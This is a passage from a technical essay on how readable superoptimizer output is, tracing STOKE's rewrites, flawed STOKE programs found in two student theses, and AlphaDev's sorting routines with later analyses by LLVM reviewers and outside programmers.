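This version joins the two halves directly in rax, where the multiplication takes its input, and adds the lower half of the product into rdi, where the answer must end up. It has a lower total latency, so STOKE would have ranked it higher, though it may not run noticeably faster because many processors can copy a register in almost no time. The search may have missed it because each saving takes more than one edit. For example, deleting the last copy without also changing the addition would leave the answer in the wrong register.

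### Outputs that are clearer than their sources

STOKE's output can be easier to read than the program it replaces. The paper's clearest example comes from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of programming tricks by Henry Warren, who also wrote Aha!. The function takes a number x that is equal to a, b or c and returns the next one in the cycle, so a becomes b, b becomes c, and c becomes a. In C, the book's version is:

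`((-(x == c)) & (a ^ c)) ^ ((-(x == a)) & (b ^ c)) ^ c`

The minus signs turn the results of the comparisons, 1 or 0, into masks like those in Massalin's programs. The trick avoids jumps on processors that lack conditional moves. GCC translated it literally into 15 instructions. STOKE found five, which start with x, a, b and c in edi, esi, edx and ecx and return the answer in rax:

| Instruction | If x = a | If x = b | If x = c |
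|---|---|---|---|
| cmpl edi, ecx | not equal | not equal | equal |
| cmovel esi, ecx | ecx = c | ecx = c | ecx = a |
| xorl edi, esi | zero | not zero | not zero |
| cmovel edx, ecx | ecx = b | ecx = c | ecx = a |
| movq rcx, rax | returns b | returns c | returns a |

The program starts with c as the answer, changes it to a if x equals c, and changes it to b if x equals a. The only odd step is the third instruction, an "exclusive or" where most programmers would write a second comparison. The exclusive or of two equal numbers is zero, so it sets the same flag a comparison would. It also overwrites a, but the program no longer needs that value. Schkufza and colleagues call the program's algorithm "intuitive" and the C version "esoteric".

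The other example, SAXPY, multiplies each element of an array x by a constant and adds the matching element of an array y. The test program does this for four elements. GCC handled them one at a time, in 23 instructions. STOKE used seven, including vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once:

| Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|
| movd edi, xmm0 | puts the constant in a vector register |
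| shufps 0, xmm0, xmm0 | makes four copies of it |
| movups (rsi,rcx,4), xmm1 | loads four elements of x |
| pmullw xmm1, xmm0 | multiplies them by the constant |
| movups (rdx,rcx,4), xmm1 | loads four elements of y |
| paddw xmm1, xmm0 | adds them to the products |
| movups xmm0, (rsi,rcx,4) | stores the results in x |

The paper uses one sentence to explain every instruction except the last. A reader also needs to know that the arrays must not overlap, because the program reads all four elements of y before it changes any element of x.

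The explanation is easy to follow, but it doesn't quite fit the printed code. The C source uses 32-bit numbers, while pmullw and paddw work on 16-bit numbers, so 1 × 65,536 + 0 gives 0. The 32-bit instructions are pmulld and paddd. Random test inputs would have exposed such a large error immediately, so this is probably a misprint. Someone who read only the explanation would also miss an apparent misprint in GCC's half of the Montgomery figure, which defines the mask that one instruction needs and then uses a different constant.

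Schkufza and colleagues report that STOKE found an "algorithmically distinct" rewrite for seven of their 28 test programs: Montgomery multiplication, SAXPY and five programs from *Hacker's Delight*, including the cycle. "Distinct" here means different from the program STOKE was given. None of the three rewrites described above depends on an idea that was new to programmers, which makes them easier to explain. A reader who knows that x86-64 has a full 64-bit multiplication, conditional moves and vector instructions already knows most of the reasons these rewrites work.

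### Wrong programs that looked clever

Two students at Delft University of Technology tested STOKE for their 2022 bachelor's theses. Both focused mainly on speed, but they also included some of STOKE's output and commented on it. Their comments are a rare record of how people outside the original group read such code.

Kowalewski (2022), in *Evaluating STOKE*, repeated four of the original experiments. For the three-value cycle he reported that STOKE's version took 1.23 seconds, compared with 2.52 for GCC's, and called it "a really efficient solution". It has four instructions:

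```
xorq  rax, rax
xchgl ecx, eax
xorq  rdx, rdx
sarq  0x1, rdx
```

The first instruction sets rax to zero. The second swaps ecx, which holds c, with eax, so c becomes the return value. The last two set rdx to zero and then halve it, which has no effect on the answer. The program was fast because it skipped most of the work. It never reads x and always returns c, which is wrong whenever x equals a or c (unless the values happen to coincide).

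Random testing would explain how this program passed STOKE's checks. STOKE picks its test inputs at random by default, and a random 32-bit number has about one chance in four billion of equaling another. In nearly every test, then, x would equal none of the three values, and the C version also returns c in that case. The validator should catch this, but STOKE's documentation lists several levels of checking, from test cases alone to a full formal proof, and Kowalewski doesn't say which one he used.

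Another of his outputs is much harder to read. The function takes an array and three positions in it, i, j and k, and returns `(arr[i] | arr[j]) ^ arr[k]`. The array's address starts in rdi and the positions in esi, edx and ecx:

| Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|
| movl edx, eax | copies j into eax |
| vmovd ecx, xmm6 | copies k into a vector register |
| vmovdqu ymm6, ymm15 | copies k into another vector register |
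| movl (rdi,rax,4), ecx | loads arr[j] |
| xchgl eax, esi | puts i in eax |
| rorw 0xc0, cx | nothing, since the processor treats a rotation by 192 places as 0 |
| orl (rdi,rax,4), ecx | combines arr[j] with arr[i] |
| pextrq 0xfa, xmm15, rax | copies k back into rax |
| xorl (rdi,rax,4), ecx | combines the result with arr[k], which completes the answer |
| xorw 0x0, di | sets the flags according to part of the array's address |
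| cmovpoq rcx, rax | copies the answer into rax if the address's lowest byte has an odd number of ones |

If the lowest byte of the address has an even number of ones, the last instruction copies nothing and the function returns k. Whether the program works therefore depends on where the array is in memory. The tests would miss this if they always put the array at a suitable address. Kowalewski describes the program as a successful rewrite with a speed-up of at least 6%, although the times in his table are 2.16 seconds for GCC and 2.39 seconds for STOKE. His version for a ten-element array also depends on the lowest byte of the address.

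Some outputs are simple. For a function that counts the ones in a 32-bit number, STOKE replaced 49 instructions with one, popcntq. This instruction counts the ones in all 64 bits of a register, so the result is right only if the upper 32 are zero. For SAXPY, a poster by Kowalewski reports far fewer instructions but almost no gain in speed, compared with a gain of about 30% in the original experiment.

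The only measure of code complexity in the thesis is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. Kowalewski used it to choose programs for STOKE to optimize but did not apply it to the results. It would have been little use for most of them anyway, because they contain no jumps and so have only one path.

The other thesis, *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE* (Schaap, 2022), tested STOKE on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions. Schaap ran STOKE five times on a floating-point version of signum, and all five resulting programs were wrong for zero. One returned −1 and the other four returned 1. Random test inputs would almost never include zero, whereas Massalin had put it among the first three tests for signum.

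Schaap also ran STOKE on a function that adds up evenly spaced numbers in a loop. STOKE usually found no improvement, but one run produced a version that could loop forever. Schaap attributes this to STOKE replacing the integer loop counter with a floating-point one. Because of rounding, adding a small number to a large enough floating-point number leaves it unchanged, so the counter might never reach its final value.

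The printed code doesn't support this. The counter is still a whole number, and the floating-point instructions don't affect when the loop stops. These are the lines that do, with the number of steps in edi:

```
xorl    eax, eax
(start of loop)
cmpl    1, eax
cmovnzl edi, eax
jne     (start of loop)
```

The counter, eax, starts at 0. Since 0 isn't 1, the conditional move sets the counter to the number of steps, and the loop repeats. On the second pass the program compares the number of steps with 1. If they are equal, the loop ends. Otherwise eax stays the same and the loop never ends. The program therefore hangs for any number of steps greater than 1, with or without rounding. (When the number is zero or negative, an earlier instruction skips the loop.)

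Schaap suspected that STOKE's test generator treats any long loop as infinite. If it discards those cases, nearly all the remaining tests would have a negative number of steps and skip the loop, so STOKE could put almost anything inside the loop.

Schaap warned that STOKE's output is risky, partly because assembly code is harder to check by hand. These are two short student projects, so they can't show how often people misread STOKE's code. But in both cases, tracing a few lines was enough to find the mistake, and the authors had the code in front of them.

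### Rewriting the output by hand

In an online discussion of *A weekend replication of STOKE, a stochastic superoptimiser*, which describes a small imitation of the system, one programmer reported using STOKE to generate vector code for decoding PNG images. They generally found it most useful to take a more cautious approach, reverse engineering STOKE's output and writing equivalent code by hand in a higher-level language such as C or Rust.

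Their reasons for not using the output directly were that the code was unmaintainable and that another run of the random search might produce something different. They still valued STOKE as a source of ideas, since it sometimes found "clever things you would never have thought of on your own".

This is a single anecdote. The programmer doesn't show the code or say how long it took to understand, and other users may have kept STOKE's output as it was. Rewriting the output in C or Rust may also lose some of the speed that STOKE found, because the compiler chooses its own instructions.

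## AlphaDev's sorting routines and their authors' explanation

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev uses a neural network to search for assembly code. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it to find routines that sort a handful of numbers. These routines matter because programs that sort long arrays split them into small pieces and call such a routine on each. The team explained some of its results in the paper, printed others without comment, and rewrote three of the routines in C++ for a widely used library.

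### Assembly code as a game

The search works like a single-player game in which each move adds one instruction to the end of a program. After each move, AlphaDev runs the unfinished program on test inputs and gives a neural network the instructions so far and the contents of the registers and memory. The network estimates which instructions are worth trying next and how well the game is likely to end. AlphaDev uses these estimates to look ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move, and it trains the network on the games it has played. The method extends AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play chess and Go.

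The score rewards correct output and, depending on the run, either a short program or a fast one. Like STOKE's, it does not reward readability. Counting ties separately, three numbers can arrive in 13 orders, four in 75 and five in 541. The tests cover all of these orders, so a routine for a fixed number of inputs that passes every test is correct, as with Ullrich and Hack's programs.

Mankowitz and colleagues also built a version that used random edits like STOKE's in place of the neural network, and gave it at least as much computing time. It never found a correct sorting routine when it started from an empty program. When it started from a good existing routine, it matched AlphaDev's shortest programs for three, four and five numbers in less time. It did worse on routines that contain jumps. In the worst case the random search tried 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev tried at most 12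 million. AlphaDev's own developers adapted and tuned the random search, so the comparison isn't independent.

AlphaDev's published programs for sorting three, four and five numbers are all sorting networks, a design programmers already knew, with a few instructions missing. AlphaDev started with nothing, so its output could have been as unfamiliar as anything from STOKE's synthesis phase.

### Sorting networks

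A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps that sorts any input of a given length. Each step, or comparator, looks at two positions and puts the smaller number in the first and the larger in the second. This network sorts three numbers, A, B and C:

1. Compare B and C.
2. Compare A and C.
3. Compare A and B.

The first step changes the input (3, 2, 1) to (3, 1, 2), the second changes that to (2, 1, 3), and the third produces (1, 2, 3). The second step always leaves the largest number in the last position, and the third puts the other two in order.

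The steps don't depend on the numbers, so the code needs no jumps. Each comparator is a four-instruction swap: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. The program also needs one instruction to load each number from memory and one to store it again. The best networks for three, four and five numbers have 3, 5 and 9 comparators, which makes 18, 28 and 46 instructions. These are exactly the human benchmarks that Mankowitz and colleagues set out to beat:

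| Routine | Human benchmark | AlphaDev | Instructions saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 29 |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 52 |

Sort 3 always sorts three numbers, while VarSort3 accepts any length up to three, and so on for the others.

For sort 3, a separate brute-force search showed that no shorter program exists. The search space contained about 10³² programs, and the search took more than three days even with pruning. The result agrees with Ullrich and Hack's minimum of eleven instructions, which excludes the three loads and three stores. Such a search was infeasible for sort 4 and above.

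### The swap move

The instruction that AlphaDev saved in sort 3 comes from the last two comparators. Mankowitz and colleagues explain it by comparing what the two versions compute:

| Position | Original network | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

Here B and C are the values after the first comparator, so B ≤ C, and leaving C out of the minimum doesn't change the result. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the "AlphaDev swap move".

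The new formulas require B ≤ C. Given 3, 1, 2, they produce 1, 2, 3. Given 3, 2, 1, they produce 2, 2, 3, which loses the 1. This can't happen in the full program, because the first comparator would already have turned 3, 2, 1 into 3, 1, 2.

The formulas show that the answer is right, but not why the program takes fewer instructions. A reader needs the program itself to see that, and Mankowitz and colleagues print it without comments in the paper's supplement. In the version below, each instruction's destination comes last, and p is the address of the first number. Each number takes four bytes, so 4(p) is the second number and 8(p) is the third.

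| Instruction | What it does | For 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| mov 4(p), r8d | loads the second number | r8d = 1 |
| mov 8(p), edx | loads the third number | edx = 2 |
| mov 8(p), ecx | loads the third number again | ecx = 2 |
| cmp r8d, ecx | compares the third number with the second | 2 is greater |
| cmovge r8d, edx | leaves the smaller one, B, in edx | edx = 1 |
| cmovl r8d, ecx | leaves the larger one, C, in ecx | ecx = 2 |
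| mov ecx, r8d | copies C | r8d = 2 |
| mov (p), eax | loads the first number, A | eax = 3 |
| cmp eax, r8d | compares C with A | 2 is less |
| cmovge eax, r8d | leaves min(A, C) in r8d | r8d = 2 |
| cmovl eax, ecx | leaves max(A, C) in ecx | ecx = 3 |
| mov ecx, 8(p) | stores the largest number | |
| cmp edx, eax | compares A with B | 3 is greater |
| cmovle edx, r8d | leaves the middle number in r8d | r8d = 2 |
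| cmovg edx, eax | leaves min(A, B) in eax | eax = 1 |
| mov r8d, 4(p) | stores the middle number | |
| mov eax, (p) | stores the smallest number | |

The missing instruction is a copy. An ordinary third comparator would swap min(A, C) with B if they were out of order, and a swap has to save one value before overwriting it. The shorter routine doesn't need the copy because the original A is still in eax. If A ≤ B, A is the smallest number and is already in the right register, and B goes in the middle. If A > B, B overwrites A, and the middle number is min(A, C), which is already in r8d.

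A reader can use this rationale to look for other places to apply the trick. It works when two of three values are already in order and the original third value is still in a register.

### The copy move

The other trick that Mankowitz and colleagues name, the copy move, comes from a network for eight numbers. Three of its comparators act on four values, which they call A, B, C and D:

| Position | Original network | AlphaDev |
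|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C, D) | min(A, B, C, D) |
| Second | max(B, min(A, C, D)) | max(B, min(A, C)) |
| Third | max(C, min(A, D)) | max(C, min(A, D)) |
| Fourth | max(A, D) | max(A, D) |

The precondition D ≥ min(A, C) means that min(A, C, D) equals min(A, C), so the program leaves out D and saves one instruction.

The values 3, 1, 4, 2 break the precondition, since 2 is less than both 3 and 4. The original comparators turn them into 1, 2, 4, 3, which isn't in order because these three steps are only part of the network. The copy move turns them into 1, 3, 4, 3 and loses the 2.

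This precondition is much harder to check than the one for the swap move, where a comparator on B and C comes just before. It depends on earlier comparators elsewhere in the eight-number network. Mankowitz and colleagues write that "one can show" it holds but include neither the argument nor the rest of the network. A reader can easily follow the substitution but has to take the precondition on trust or work out why it holds.

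### Sorting up to four numbers

VarSort4 sorts two, three or four numbers. The human benchmark checks the length and then jumps to a separate network for each case. Those three networks take 8, 18 and 28 instructions, which accounts for 54 of the benchmark's 66. AlphaDev's version has only 37 because the cases share code. Mankowitz and colleagues explain it with a flow diagram, which amounts to this:

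1. If there are two numbers, sort them and return.
2. Otherwise, sort the first three.
3. If there are only three, return.
4. Otherwise, put the fourth number in its place among the other three.

"Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning" attributes the savings to the last step. Three comparators are enough to place a fourth number among three that are already sorted, while a complete network for four numbers has five. If AlphaDev's code uses this method, it sorts four numbers with six comparators, one more than necessary. The program would then be shorter because it reuses the code for three numbers, not because it does less work.

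The diagram gives the rationale for the routine as a whole. A programmer could use it to write a similar routine, but it doesn't show how AlphaDev carried out the last step in so few instructions.

Short programs with jumps are not necessarily fast. Mankowitz and colleagues timed a sample of correct programs and found that length and running time correlated almost perfectly for routines without jumps. Among the routines with jumps, VarSort4 showed no correlation, and longer VarSort5 programs tended to be faster. They therefore ran separate AlphaDev searches for speed. The resulting programs were about 4% to 6% faster than the benchmarks, a much smaller difference than in length.

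### Listings without comments

The supplement contains twelve programs, four each for sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5. The sort 3 programs have 17, 18, 19 and 20 instructions and look quite different, but tracing them shows that they all follow the same plan with different registers. The three longer ones contain one, two and three instructions, respectively, that have no effect on the result. One of these instructions loads a number into a register that the next instruction overwrites.

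The 42-instruction sort 5 saves four instructions, the most of any fixed-length routine, but Mankowitz and colleagues don't say where each saving comes from. A trace shows that the program has nine comparators, like the benchmark, but four of them work without a copy. One of the four is the swap move, and the other three mirror it by leaving a redundant number out of a maximum instead of a minimum.

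For example, by late in the program, a comparator has ordered two numbers, X and Y, so that Y ≤ X. The program has also computed the larger of Y and a third number, M, and must now find the largest of all three. Since Y ≤ X, max(X, Y, M) equals max(X, M), and M is still in a register.

This idea is no harder to understand than the swap move, but it is much harder to find in the listing because the code keeps reusing registers for different values. Six of the 42 instructions write to r9d, which holds an input at one point, the smallest of all five numbers at another, and the fourth-smallest at the end.

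The code around the sort 4 programs also contains a mistake. Each listing ends with a list of the registers it changes, which tells the C++ compiler not to keep anything important in them. All four sort 4 programs change r10d, but none of their lists includes it. If the compiler builds one of these programs into a larger function and keeps a value in r10d, the program will overwrite that value. It will still sort the numbers correctly, so a test of the sorting alone could miss the problem.

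Mankowitz and colleagues explain their longest programs the least. For VarSort5, they report the length and speed but give no flow diagram. They also report saving three instructions on sort 6, two on sort 7 and one on sort 8. The copy move presumably accounts for the one saved on sort 8, but they don't explain the other five in the paper or its supplement. They released the code for all these routines with exhaustive tests, so anyone can check that the programs work, but readers have to work out why from the instructions.

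### From assembly to C++

The short sorting routines in libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project, had not changed in over a decade. To replace them, Mankowitz and colleagues "reverse engineered" AlphaDev's assembly code for sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5 into C++. The library therefore contains AlphaDev's method but not its assembly code, and the compiler turns the C++ into instructions for whatever processor a program will run on.

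For sort 5, the AlphaDev researchers used a 43-instruction program rather than the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++. They give no further reason, but the longer program is also easier to express. It saves three copies, all with the swap move, so one small helper function covers them. The 42-instruction program would need another helper for the mirror-image cases.

In January 2022, more than a year before the AlphaDev paper appeared, Gelmi (2022) submitted the C++ code to LLVM under the title *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. Gelmi wrote that the functions had been generated by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AlphaDev, and included benchmark results but did not explain how the functions worked.

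Within half an hour, Klauser (2022), one of the reviewers, objected that "`__magic_swap` is a really bad name" for a helper function. Two days later, Klauser guessed that the code was fast because the compiler could use conditional moves, but added that he hadn't looked closely at the logic yet. Another reviewer, O'Dwyer (2022), had only "glanced briefly" at it.

In February Dionne (2022) summed up the patch in much the same way, asking whether conditional moves were "basically where the improvements come from". Dionne later suggested renaming `__sort5_internal` to `__sort5_maybe_branchless`, since "at least it explains what it does". In April Dionne accepted the patch, calling it a "no-brainer" now that it applied only to a few kinds of comparison known to benefit. So the reviewers wanted names that described the code and an explanation of why it was fast. In these comments they don't discuss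 why the swap move gives the right answer.

The routines had tests, including a check added by the patch that the output contains the same numbers as the input. This check would catch a faulty swap move that produced 2, 2, 3.

### What remains in the library

The swap move is still in LLVM's source code, in a helper function called `__partially_sorted_swap`. A comment above it says that it puts three values in order "under the assumption that" the second and third already are. This is the precondition B ≤ C in words. With shorter names, the function does this:

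```
r1  = z < x
tmp = r1 ? z : x
z   = r1 ? x : z
r2  = tmp < y
x   = r2 ? x : y
y   = r2 ? y : tmp
```

The expression `r ? a : b` means a if r is true and b if it is false, and a compiler can often turn it into a conditional move. The first three lines leave the smaller of x and z in tmp and the larger in z. If tmp is less than y, tmp must be the original x, because z was not less than y, so x is already in the right place. Otherwise y is the smallest, and the last two lines move it to x and put tmp in the middle.

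The precondition B ≤ C is a better guide than any one example of failure. When it holds, the paper's formulas, the C++ function and the last part of the 17-instruction program all agree, but when it doesn't, they can give different wrong answers. For A, B, C = 3, 2, 1, the formulas give 2, 2, 3 and the C++ function gives 3, 2, 3. The last part of the program would give 2, 1, 3, which keeps all the numbers but leaves them out of order.

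Sort 3 now uses one ordinary swap and one call to the helper. Sort 5 uses three of each and compares the same positions in the same order as AlphaDev's 43-instruction program. Sort 4 uses five ordinary swaps. The library uses these versions only for plain numbers in simple ascending or descending order, and keeps the older code for everything else.

Some of the comments around the new code are misleading. The one above sort 3 reads "stable, 2-3 compares, 0-2 swaps", which describes the older version further down. The new version always makes three comparisons. It also isn't stable: equal items may not keep their original order, because its ordinary swap exchanges equal numbers. This is harmless when equal numbers are identical, but a programmer who trusted the comment and reused the code for records with several fields could find that equal records had changed order.

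Programmers have continued to tidy the code. In August 2024 Klauser removed the separate `_maybe_branchless` functions, according to LLVM's change log, so that the compiler chooses between two functions with the same name. Earlier that year Ashouri (2024), in *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, proposed clarifying a true-or-false variable in each helper by making it true only when a swap was necessary. This would also have made the compiled sort 3 one instruction shorter on x86-64. The current source doesn't include the change. AlphaDev's sort 3 was the shortest possible in assembly, but its C++ translation could evidently still be improved.

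### Where the speed came from

Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new C++ routines were up to 70% faster for five numbers and about 1.7% faster for arrays of more than 250,000. The full results, in the supplement, vary around those figures. On an Intel Skylake processor, the time for five 32-bit integers fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds (71%). On an AMD Zen 2, the time for five floating-point numbers fell by 79%. For arrays of 262,144 numbers, where the short routines are only a small part of the work, the results ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, depending on the processor and the type of number.

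Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gains to both the absence of jumps and the swap move. Removing the jumps probably mattered far more, judging by their own figures. The running time of sort 4, which doesn't use the swap move, fell by 57% to 75%, while that of sort 3, which does, fell by 49% to 67%. Sort 4 improved more than sort 3 on all three processors and for all three types of number. Outside programmers later disputed how new and how fast the routines were.

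The comparison is imperfect because the old routines for three and four numbers also differed from each other. But it fits Dionne's summary of the patch, so most of the speed probably came from ordinary sorting networks, which needed no new explanation.

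## What outside programmers found in AlphaDev's code

AlphaDev's C++ routines were public for more than a year before the paper came out, and at least one programmer found the trick by reading them. Kutenin (2022) briefly discusses AlphaDev's patch near the end of *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, which describes a long project at Google to replace libc++'s sorting algorithm. Kutenin compiled the new sort 3, saw that it was one instruction shorter than an ordinary sorting network, and guessed that reinforcement learning had found this saving.

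His post lists the eight instructions that two ordinary comparators would use and marks the copy that the swap move makes unnecessary. It doesn't mention that the shorter version, unlike ordinary comparators, is correct only if it handles ties a certain way. It sorts 2, 1, 1 correctly only if the last two conditional moves also run when the numbers compared are equal. Otherwise it returns 2, 1, 2.

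Kutenin understood the trick well enough to say where else it would work. He wrote that none of the best networks for four numbers has a pair of comparators in the right position, while the network for five has up to three such pairs. He left open which networks have the most. He also expected removing the copy to yield almost no gain in speed, because a modern processor handles such copies in almost no time.

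### A snippet that returned 2, 1, 3

Many more people looked at the code after Google DeepMind (2023) announced the results on June 7. Justine Tunney, who writes a C library, translated the paper's short example from pseudo-assembly into real x86 assembly, ran it on 3, 1, 2, and got 2, 1, 3, which is not in sorted order.

She then found a comment in the library's source code saying that the helper function assumes the second and third values are already in order. She concluded from this that the example was only one part of a sorting routine, and complained that neither the paper nor the announcement had said so.

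She was right about that, but it doesn't explain her result. The second and third numbers in her test, 1 and 2, were already in order, so the fragment should have worked. A trace shows what went wrong. Here a, b and c are the three inputs, and each instruction's destination comes last:

| Instruction | What it does | For 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| mov (rdi), P | loads a | P = 3 |
| mov 8(rdi), Q | loads b | Q = 1 |
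| mov 16(rdi), R | loads c | R = 2 |
| mov R, S | copies c | S = 2 |
| cmp P, R | compares c with a | 2 is less |
| cmovg P, R | leaves min(a, c) in R | R = 2 |
| cmovl P, S | leaves max(a, c) in S | S = 3 |
| cmp S, Q | compares b with max(a, c) | 1 is less |
| cmovg Q, P | copies b into P if b is greater | P = 3 |
| cmovg S, Q | copies max(a, c) into Q if b is greater | Q = 1 |
| mov R, (rdi) | stores the first result | 2 |
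| mov Q, 8(rdi) | stores the second result | 1 |
| mov P, 16(rdi) | stores the third result | 3 |

The code never compares b with the smaller of a and c, so it fails whenever b is the smallest. It sorts three of the six orders of three different numbers, those in which c is less than b. It fails on the other three, including the already sorted 1, 2, 3, which it turns into 1, 2, 1. If b and c are equal, it works only when a is at least as large as they are, so 1, 2, 2 also becomes 1, 2, 1.

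Tunney's version therefore needs the second and third numbers in descending order, the opposite of the order given in the library's comment. The likely cause is the direction of the comparisons. In her notation, a "greater" move after `cmp P, R` takes effect when R is greater than P. If the pseudo-assembly used the opposite convention, R would hold max(A, C) and Q would hold max(min(A, C), B), which are the paper's formulas for the third and second positions.

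Despite this, she found the trick. Her complete version of sort 3 adds the missing first comparator and marks the copy instruction that AlphaDev removed. The routine works with or without that instruction, which she says looks as if it does something but does nothing. She described the search less accurately, as deleting instructions at random to see what breaks. That description is closer to the random-edit program that the AlphaDev team built for comparison.

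She also marked the two remaining copies with the question "can it go?" On x86 neither can simply be deleted, because each saves a value that the code still needs. Her ARM version, which has 13 instructions, needs no copies because ARM's conditional instruction writes its result to a third register and leaves both inputs unchanged. AlphaDev's trick saves nothing there, since there is no copy to remove.

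### Sort 5 in six lines

Tunney translated the library's C++ into plain C, which she said she would have liked to see in the paper. Her sort 5 has two helpers. `Sort2` puts two values in order, and `PartialSort3` puts three in order if the last two already are. The function has six lines, one for each step:

| Step | Helper | Values it puts in order | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Sort2` | a and b | none |
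| 2 | `Sort2` | d and e | none |
| 3 | `PartialSort3` | c, d and e | d and e in order, from step 2 |
| 4 | `Sort2` | b and e | none |
| 5 | `PartialSort3` | a, c and d | c and d in order, from step 3 |
| 6 | `PartialSort3` | b, c and d | c and d in order, from step 5 |

Tunney wrote that this function helped her better understand the research. When she compiled it for ARM, it used 11 registers, and she doubted that anyone could keep 11 variables in mind at once. Naming the recurring three-value step lets a reader follow the code without keeping track of all 11.

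The names also make the preconditions easy to check, since an earlier step takes care of each one.

She doesn't explain why these six steps sort five numbers, but in this form the explanation takes only a few sentences. The first three steps sort a and b as one group and c, d and e as another. The largest number is then at the end of one group, in b or e, and the fourth step puts it in e. The smallest is at the start of one group, in a or c, and the fifth step puts it in a. The last step sorts the remaining three. A programmer who knew this could write the routine again from memory, which would be very hard to do from the 43 assembly instructions.

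The routines didn't help her own program. A sorting function for long arrays ran at 255 megabytes per second with them and 275 without, so she left them out.

### "Incomprehensible", or one saved move

Two commenters in an online discussion of the announcement gave seemingly contradictory judgments. One, who had reviewed AlphaDev's work on both sorting and hashing, wrote that it had found no completely new approaches but had "converged to something incomprehensible for humans". Another replied that the sorting result saved only one move instruction and wasn't new, since the code was just an unrolled insertion sort on three elements.

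The second commenter mentioned reporting a bug in libc++'s sort in 2014, which identifies him as Orson Peters, a specialist in sorting algorithms. Peters (2014), in *[PATCH] Bug 20837*, showed that the library's sort could take time proportional to the square of the number of items, which the C++ standard forbids. In 2023, Peters called the AlphaDev research good but objected to the publicity about new algorithms and a 70% gain in speed. He attributed the gain to the library not having had jump-free sorting networks until then.

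Insertion sort takes numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. "Unrolled" means that the steps appear one after another instead of in a loop. This describes AlphaDev's sort 3 well: the first comparator orders two of the numbers, and the rest of the code inserts the third. (An ordinary insertion sort stops once it finds the right place, while this code always makes every comparison.)

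A programmer could write a working sort 3 from Peters's phrase. The phrase doesn't explain the saved move, though, because it describes the older 18-instruction network equally well. The move is unnecessary because the original value is still in its register when the code needs it.

The reviewer seems to have had the search's raw output in mind, which is a list of moves between registers with nothing labeled "insertion sort". A reader can trace every instruction and prove the program correct by running it on all 13 orders without noticing the resemblance. Peters already knew the method and recognized it. So sort 3 can be hard to understand from the listing but simple once someone has named the method.

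Kutenin and Tunney both understood sort 3 well enough to predict its uses or rewrite it, so "incomprehensible" is still too strong a word for it. The word may fit the hashing code better. A hash function turns a piece of data into a number that a program can use to look the data up quickly, and a good one spreads its results evenly. According to the reviewer, AlphaDev's version for strings of 9 to 16 bytes replaced two multiplications with one multiplication and a rotation, which shifts the bits and moves any pushed off one end to the other.

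Each of those operations is easy to trace, but there is no single right answer to check the result against. The evidence that the function was good enough came from a test suite, which it "almost passed", and from real workloads, not from a proof. Another commenter asked why rotating by a fixed amount should help at all, and got only a guess in reply.

### Shorter than the shortest program

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort 3. Neri (2023) gives two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

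The first program has 14 instructions and a loop. It orders the first two numbers and compares the larger with the third. If those two are out of order, it swaps them and jumps back to order the first two again. For example, 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. The loop makes the program shorter by reusing the instructions that order the first two numbers.

The second has 15 instructions and no jumps. It makes all three possible comparisons, then looks up in a table where each number should go:

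| Order | b < a? | c < b? | c < a? | a goes to | b goes to | c goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b ≤ c | no | no | no | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| a ≤ c < b | no | yes | no | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| c < a ≤ b | no | yes | yes | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| b < a ≤ c | yes | no | no | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| b ≤ c < a | yes | no | yes | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| c < b < a | yes | yes | yes | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The code packs the results of the three comparisons into one number by doubling it and adding the carry flag after each comparison. Two of the eight combinations are impossible, such as c < b and b < a without c < a, and Neri's table has a 9 in those places. The program is shorter than AlphaDev's and its method is easier to explain, although it relies on 24 bytes of data that don't count toward its length.

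The program also has a precondition that Neri doesn't mention. The function takes signed integers, and the comments beside the code describe signed comparisons, but the carry flag records an unsigned comparison. Given −1, 0, 1, the program would return 0, 1, −1. Massalin's program for ordering two numbers has the same limitation, and the same fix would work here.

Both programs show that the claim was too broad, but neither shows that the brute-force search was wrong. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues describe their setting as "branchless conditional assembly", which excludes the loop. The table version uses additions and subtractions with carry, while Ullrich and Hack presume that the search covered only moves, comparisons and conditional moves. Ullrich and Hack confirmed the minimum length for programs limited to those instructions. Using x86's minimum and maximum instructions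 for vector registers, they sorted three numbers in eight instructions instead of eleven, not counting loads and stores.

Neri also timed AlphaDev's sort 3 against a plain C++ version of the ordinary network. After he subtracted the time to read the test data, AlphaDev's code took 1.06 to 1.29 times as long, depending on the compiler and processor. The C++ version compiles to 18 instructions, which a reader can match one to one with the lines of source. Neri did not claim it was original, since someone had very likely written it before.

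In Ullrich and Hack's tests, AlphaDev's code was faster than Neri's best when timed alone (6.7 milliseconds against 7.1), but slower inside a quicksort (787 against 776) and a mergesort (1,297 against 1,220). Judging by its instruction counts, Neri's best program in both sorts was the one with the table. A simple handwritten C++ version that swaps local variables was within about 2% of AlphaDev's time in all three tests, so the less familiar code gained very little.

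### Every shortest program for three numbers

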